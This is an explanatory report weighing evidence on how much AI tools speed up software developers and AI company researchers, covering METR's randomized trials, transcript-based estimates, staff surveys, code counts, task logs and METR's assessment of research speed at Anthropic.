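Without random assignment, a comparison of work done with and without AI mixes the effect of AI with people's choices about when to use it. If a developer gives AI the routine jobs and keeps the awkward ones, the AI jobs will take less time even if the tool is useless. Differences between people cause the same problem. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers while the company was introducing AI coding agents. They estimated that engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull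 requests than they would have otherwise. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging adds it to the project.) But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. For one of the two tools, those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. The accuracy of the 24% estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical analysis adjusted for such differences.

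### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial. METR recruited only 16 developers, all experienced contributors to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

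Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided whether to allow AI for each task, almost always by a simulated coin flip. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

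METR defined the tasks before assigning them because AI can inflate other measures of output. For example, it may write longer code that does the same thing, or lead people to split one change into several pull requests.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation doesn't explain. Including F adjusts for differences in task difficulty. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is e^β − 1.

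Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times showed a 34% increase, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would mean they had worked 1.25x as fast with AI. Their measured speed with AI was about 0.84x their speed without it. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

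The developers were reasonable judges of how long their work would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to observe because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. Using AI was optional, so developers who realised that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

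Three more factors concerned the code. The developers knew it very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had more experience with. The projects were also large and complicated, which made the AI more likely to edit the wrong place, and they relied on unwritten conventions. The fifth factor was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and in the recorded sessions with AI they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

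The evidence went against six explanations, most of them possible faults in the experiment:

- Developers rarely broke the rules. METR found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it had forbidden AI.
- An unfamiliar editor was not to blame, because developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were 24% slower with AI.
- Abandoned tasks did not explain the result either. Developers who finished everything they had promised to do were 21% slower.
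- Measuring time from the recordings instead of the developers' own reports made almost no difference.
- Other statistical methods gave similar results.
- The developers mostly used models that were among the best available at the time.

For the other ten, the evidence was mixed or missing. Developers may have overused AI because they were in an experiment, or done more thorough work because AI made extras easier to add. They may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Lack of practice is another possible cause, but 16 developers were too few to settle the question. At first, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated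 benefit for experienced users to roughly zero.

The small sample also leaves the exact size of the slowdown uncertain. A method that accounted for the choice of developers as well as tasks gave somewhat wider confidence intervals, and the original interval only just excluded zero effect. The trial is much stronger evidence against the large speedup everyone had predicted, though only for experts working on mature code with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues thought AI might still help substantially with small new projects or unfamiliar code. Most of the tasks date from February and March, before Claude 4 Opus was released.

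### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a broader group of developers. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In February, METR (2026) published the raw results with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
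| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Lifland and colleagues summarise the second trial as 1.04x to 1.2x uplift. Those numbers are the central estimates for the two groups, not the limits of an uncertainty range. Both groups' confidence intervals include a slowdown from AI, and the returning group's also includes a speed of 1.6x.

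The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to take part if they would have to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer, who avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

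A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three, which cuts her total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If she kept those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of only 5%.

Other problems arose after METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slower ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short. Developers who used several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also had trouble reporting how long a task took.

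METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much. It thinks the results are likely to be a lower bound because some developers and tasks are missing, though these seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated an overall speedup of about 6%, which rose to 20% when it deliberately favoured the tasks and developers for which AI seemed most useful. The reanalysis could not include developers who refused to take part at all, and they may benefit most from AI.

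The first trial had this problem too. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* withheld tasks from the study that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones that were hard to define. If others did the same, the true effect in early 2025 was better than a 19% slowdown, by an unknown amount.

Each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. Shorter and better-paid trials would persuade more developers to follow the rules but would be more expensive. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would volunteer, and the estimates would be less precise. Giving everyone the same prepared tasks would prevent developers from choosing their own but would make the trials much less realistic.

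### Trials with other tasks and participants

Most other trials have found that AI helps, but under easier conditions. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several, including a 2023 study by Peng and colleagues and trials at Google and ANZ Bank. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) adds three field experiments by Cui and colleagues.

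| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | Writing a basic web server | 56% faster |
| ANZ Bank | About 100 staff | Short algorithm problems | 42% faster |
| Google | 96 of its developers | One realistic task set by the researchers | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | Their ordinary work | 26% more tasks completed |
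| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source experts | Their own tasks in familiar code | 19% more time |

The largest gain came on a small, self-contained program of a kind that probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. The Google result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences in skill and familiarity with the task. Cui and colleagues studied real work, but a count of completed tasks can rise because people divide their work differently. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that even among trials in real workplaces, some found a significant rise in merged pull requests and others found no significant change.

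Experience alone does not explain the differences in results. Less experienced developers gained most in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, but at Google senior developers were faster with AI than junior ones. Familiarity with the code may matter more than years in the job, since METR's participants were experienced developers who also knew their code well.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reported a trial in which developers used a programming library that was new to them. AI did not make them significantly more efficient on average, and it weakened their understanding. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a test of what they had just used. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

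*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar loss of understanding and a clear gain in speed. Students using AI spent an average of 5.9 minutes on the hardest task, compared with 11.4 minutes for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of those who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others.

Later trials are harder to interpret because they always compare developers using AI with people working unaided. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. A trial would then show a growing benefit from AI even if the tools had not improved.

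### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Since developers were increasingly unwilling to work without AI, METR tried a method that doesn't ask them to. In February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, METR calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

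METR estimated the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. It estimated the time without AI by having one language model summarise each transcript and another estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero. For example, if a person sent messages in two windows (20 minutes) and the agent produced work that would have taken an engineer two hours, the factor would be six.

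The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. When METR asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made their work that day, their answers were all lower than the figures calculated from the transcripts. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, developers' own estimates were too high.

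The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. The 2025 trial had people complete tasks one by one, so it may have missed some of the benefit that agents can now provide.

METR nevertheless describes the factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. They cover only the work for which staff chose to use AI. Staff also tend to do what they are good at, so without AI they would often have needed less time than the language model estimated for a generic engineer.

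People also change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which suggests an uplift of 1.5x. The old day's work would now take six hours, which suggests 1.33x. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the increase in value is between the two. It is 1.41x under METR's formula, which defines value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

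The gap widens as AI gets better. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67x on the old work and 3x on the new, while the value rises by 2.24x. Transcripts record the new work, including the low-value extras that METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In a check of eight pull requests by one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that this person would not have done without AI. Epoch AI has also used language models to estimate how long AI-assisted coding would have taken without AI, and it treats its results as an upper bound for the same reason.

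### Code that passes its tests

A transcript can also make work look more finished than it is. METR's language model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. In March, METR (2026) examined a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real issues in open-source projects and automated tests check the result.

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

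Even on this more generous scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke existing code or did not solve the problem. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

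The finding makes METR's first trial less surprising. The best models of early 2025 could pass the tests on 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems, yet experts in the trial worked more slowly when they used similar models. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small number of tasks from the trial, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Someone has to fix the code that fails review, which reduces the time saved.

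Using AI to write code may do little harm to later work on it. Borg and colleagues randomly assigned developers to extend programs that others had written either with late-2024 AI tools or without AI. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of program in how long the extensions took or in the quality of the code.

### Applying the results to AI companies

These trials test coding, so even a precise result would measure how much AI tools improve productivity in coding, not in research labour as a whole. METR's first trial also excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code.

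It's unclear whether AI would help a company's researchers code more or less than it helped METR's developers. Researchers who know a large internal codebase well may be slowed down for some of the same reasons. But they also write short experimental programs that nobody will have to maintain, which is closer to the work where Becker and colleagues expected AI to do well. They also have newer models, sometimes before the public does. Kokotajlo therefore uses the follow-up's 1.04x only as a rough lower bound on coding uplift.

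Developers' tendency to overestimate their speed with AI probably applies more widely than the 19% slowdown. In the first trial, they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5, which is a reason for caution about staff surveys such as Anthropic's, where the average estimate was 4x. The error may not be the same size in those surveys, though, because a large speedup should be easier to notice than a small one.

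An AI company could run its own trial, but it would have to withhold AI from randomly chosen parts of its researchers' work, and the researchers who benefit most from AI would have the strongest reason to refuse. METR has encouraged AI companies to apply the transcript method to their own staff and publish the results. That would be much cheaper than a trial, but it would only give another upper bound on the speedup.

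## What AI companies report about their own researchers

AI companies publish three kinds of data about their own research staff: surveys of employees, counts of what they produce, and logs of the tasks they hand to AI agents. Only the surveys are meant to measure labour uplift directly. The counts and logs are more objective, but estimating uplift from them requires several assumptions.

### Staff surveys

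Anthropic has surveyed some of its staff about several new models and published the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In an early survey, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic asked only seven researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought it could. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, employees estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. If he meant the pace of AI progress as a whole, his figure implies a labour uplift of 1.4x to 1.6x under Redwood Research's weights, which is still below the median employee's estimate.

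The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the poll, 130 employees from across the research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. The model's April system card reported the result as a geometric mean of 4x. Very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For answers of 2x and 8x, the geometric mean is 4x and the ordinary average is 5x.

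The question was sensibly restricted to existing projects, which excludes the extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy. But "output" is ambiguous. A researcher who writes code 4x faster and one who does everything 4x faster might both answer 4x, although the first may have a labour uplift of only 1.6x to 2x. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

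Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a true 4x uplift across all work would be a far more radical result than Anthropic seemed to believe. By his formula, it would make overall AI progress about 1.75x as fast, or between 1.3x and 2.1x with other weights he considers plausible. Yet Anthropic stated that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. By Greenblatt's formula, 5.3x would be enough for a doubling, and 40x would make progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for uplifts below about 30x. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of research, or it did not regard the survey's 4x as an uplift across all work.

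Greenblatt's own guess in April was 1.55x, with low confidence. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He wrote that if he came to believe 4x, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years.

Progress later in the year was faster than Greenblatt expected. He had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's outside assessment in November found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding weakens the case for an uplift as low as 1.55x in the autumn, but it is less informative about March, when employees had weaker models.

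METR had criticised an earlier staff survey for a different reason. Anthropic used that survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that the survey did little to support it. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took Anthropic's planned corrections into account.

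METR also thought the risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher would miss this, because someone the model had made three times as productive could still truthfully answer "no". The March poll solved two of these problems by using a much larger sample and asking for a multiple, but people still find it hard to judge their own uplift, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

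In METR's survey of AI users, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, people's answers depend on what they have read about AI as well as on their experience.

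In an OpenAI survey, the median respondent of 101 would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the alternative was to have no agents, 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, an uplift of 1.67x. The equivalent serial labour acceleration would be lower, because the question compares agents with extra people rather than with faster people. The companies, models and questions all differ, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's 4x. But people may be more careful when they have to imagine losing colleagues than when they only have to name a multiple.

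### Counts of code and experiments

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, compared with a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic reports that its average engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024.

The two numbers are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge, and it is unlikely that people were typing more code than before. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes files that other software generated. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

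Neither number measures productivity. Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than 2x as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of that code would have very little value. A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied that good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge, so Greenblatt could be right only if standards had fallen a long way.

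Anthropic's staff disagree somewhat about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Well-written code can still have little value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says they would not otherwise have been made, so Claude did not save the company four years of labour.

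A change in staff could also raise the average. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people cannot explain the whole increase. They also found that human attention now limits what agents can contribute. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

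OpenAI counts experiments as well as code. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Experiments are closer than lines of code to what a laboratory wants from its researchers, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without any help from AI.

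### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what 8x as much code implies about labour uplift. He began with the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic model of how two inputs combine:

Y = C^β · O^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work a researcher does, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves O unchanged, the uplift is M^β. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

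The formula fixes how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking about results. Since nobody knows how well it does in AI research, Kwa also used a more general model that leaves this open. It is called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the labour uplift, and g is the factor by which AI multiplies the code written per hour. The elasticity σ is higher when code is a better substitute for other work, and setting it to 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas result. Anthropic has published M but not g, so Kwa chose values of σ and solved for the other unknowns.

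| Elasticity σ | Code per hour (g) | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding. In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so she now codes for only 7 hours, which leaves 33 for everything else, and must produce 23x as much code per hour. In the last row, code is a good substitute, so she codes for 33 hours and needs a speed-up of only 4.8x. Her speed-up is smaller than in the first row, but she gets more value from the additional code. These two effects nearly cancel when M is close to 7.4, so the uplift is stable partly because Anthropic's figure happens to be 8.

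An 8x increase also rules out the extreme case in which code is worthless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double her other work, from 20 hours to 40, and would have no use for more than twice as much code.

Kwa assumes AI helps only with coding, which makes his estimate conservative. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3x faster, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 3.22x. His other assumptions could make the estimate too high.

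The calculation also assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, although AI code can be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had worked both with and without AI added between 1.22x and 2.57x as many lines when they were allowed to use it. Correcting for the central estimate of 1.83x would reduce Anthropic's 8x to 4.4x and the Cobb-Douglas uplift to 2.1x. AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. A version of the model that allows for this gives an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x before correcting for wordiness and 1.84x to 2.08x after.

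Kwa doubts that wordier AI-written code explains much of the growth in code per person, which was 2.5x its old level in late 2025, 5.8x in early 2026 and 8x in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier.

The result depends just as much on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If the share was a third, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is exactly 2x, and if it was a quarter, the uplift is 1.7x.

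The weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time to produce the most valuable research. Under this assumption, a large increase in code is evidence that the code was worth writing. But people may write more because working with agents is fun, or because their company encourages it. Kwa admits that the assumption is somewhat dubious, and outsiders cannot check it.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thought 2x was plausible but that Kwa had put too much weight on a single number. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5x as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase may be nearer 2.5x. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess.

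Kwa concluded that the uplift from coding agents was probably over 2x, and perhaps 2.5x. His argument is more convincing as evidence against a very small uplift. With β at one half, the uplift falls below 2x if more than half of the new code is padding, which is easy to imagine. For the uplift to be as low as 1.2x, more than four fifths of the new code would have to be padding.

### OpenAI's task logs

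OpenAI also studies records of the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. The Rundown AI reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

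OpenAI had explained its method in September. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and the analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would have taken. The logs cover most use of coding agents. OpenAI's definition of a researcher includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result a great deal. If 100 tasks produced 30 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 40 uncertain outcomes, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

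The tasks are also not a random sample of research, because researchers choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, with success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grew from 30% to 70% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September figures show a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. But researchers were also delegating harder and longer work over time, which would tend to lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of these changes, but not for differences between tasks of the same length.

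Uplift depends on the time researchers spend giving instructions and checking results, so a success rate alone doesn't measure it. If a three-hour task takes 20 minutes to explain and check, and the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails, a 23% success rate cuts the average time to 2.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.1x. A 46% success rate cuts it to just under two hours, a speed-up of 1.5x. These speed-ups apply only to the tasks that researchers delegate.

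Agents can also be useful on tasks they don't finish alone, and counting only unaided completions leaves out that benefit. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

The amount of agent work has grown even faster than the success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. These figures show how much OpenAI values its agents, but they measure an input to research, not its results. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6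 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic used a similar method to assess its own logs. A Claude Code session counted as successful if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. OpenAI's rates are much lower, but the companies define success and difficulty differently, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic's agents are better.

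Anthropic also used its logs to test judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unproductive direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the models improved from one to the next than that AI has better judgement than researchers.

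In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart that sorts its research and development work by how much of it Claude does. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The chart gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time, and it relies partly on ratings by Claude.

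The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, while OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate. For example, if OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would complete 23% of the total.

Claude may lead a quarter of the work without speeding researchers up much. If the tasks that Claude led took no human time at all and it gave no help with the others, researchers would finish the same work 1.35x faster. If Claude led 75% of the work, the speed-up would be 4x, and at 90% it would be 10x. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest parts of a process limit how fast the whole can go. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Claude also helps with tasks that it does not lead, so the true uplift could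 be higher than 1.35x.

The rapid rise since February has encouraged people to extrapolate. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Both curves assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over, and the test of researchers' strongest decisions is a reason to doubt that assumption.

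### Interests, comparisons and changing work

These figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the tools they are measuring, so a large uplift is good advertising. Anthropic also has a reason to report a small uplift, because it treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold for additional risk. Its use of staff surveys illustrates both incentives. It cited one in its February risk report to argue that AI was not close to automating research, and another in its June essay to show how much AI was already speeding up its work. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. They could check the logs and the ratings, but not what would have happened without AI.

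They would need a comparison group for that, and none of the three kinds of data has one. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the models improved, but the companies also acquired more computing power, hired more people and reorganised their work around agents. Following the same employees over time, as Wilmers and colleagues did, removes the effect of hiring but not of the other changes. Employees who answer a survey have to imagine the comparison, and they have less and less experience of working without AI to base their answers on.

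Researchers also take on different work when AI makes some tasks easier. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. An outside summary, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was work they would not have done otherwise. This extra work increases the amount of code, and it can fill the task logs with jobs that researchers delegated because they were easy for an agent. The March 2026 poll tried to exclude it, but relied on employees' judgement of what they would otherwise have done. A record of how researchers divide their working hours would usefully supplement all three kinds of data. Kwa points out that if Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time coding, then σ is close to 1, while a much smaller share would mean that other work had become the bottleneck.

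## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company and study its records. Their study is so far the only outside examination of an AI company's research speed with deep access to internal data. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. The finding led many forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, although Anthropic had removed much of the evidence behind it before publication.

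### Access, payment and redactions

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

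Anthropic invited METR but did not pay it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. That gives METR a reason to be polite, but it's not obvious whether politeness would lead it to report a higher speed or a lower one.

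Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's findings did depend on evidence that Anthropic removed, which included most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

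### The slope of Anthropic's capability index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. With AI models as the students and benchmarks as the questions, a common form is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

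*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when *C* equals *D*. Every result helps place models and benchmarks on the same scale, so no model needs a score on every benchmark.

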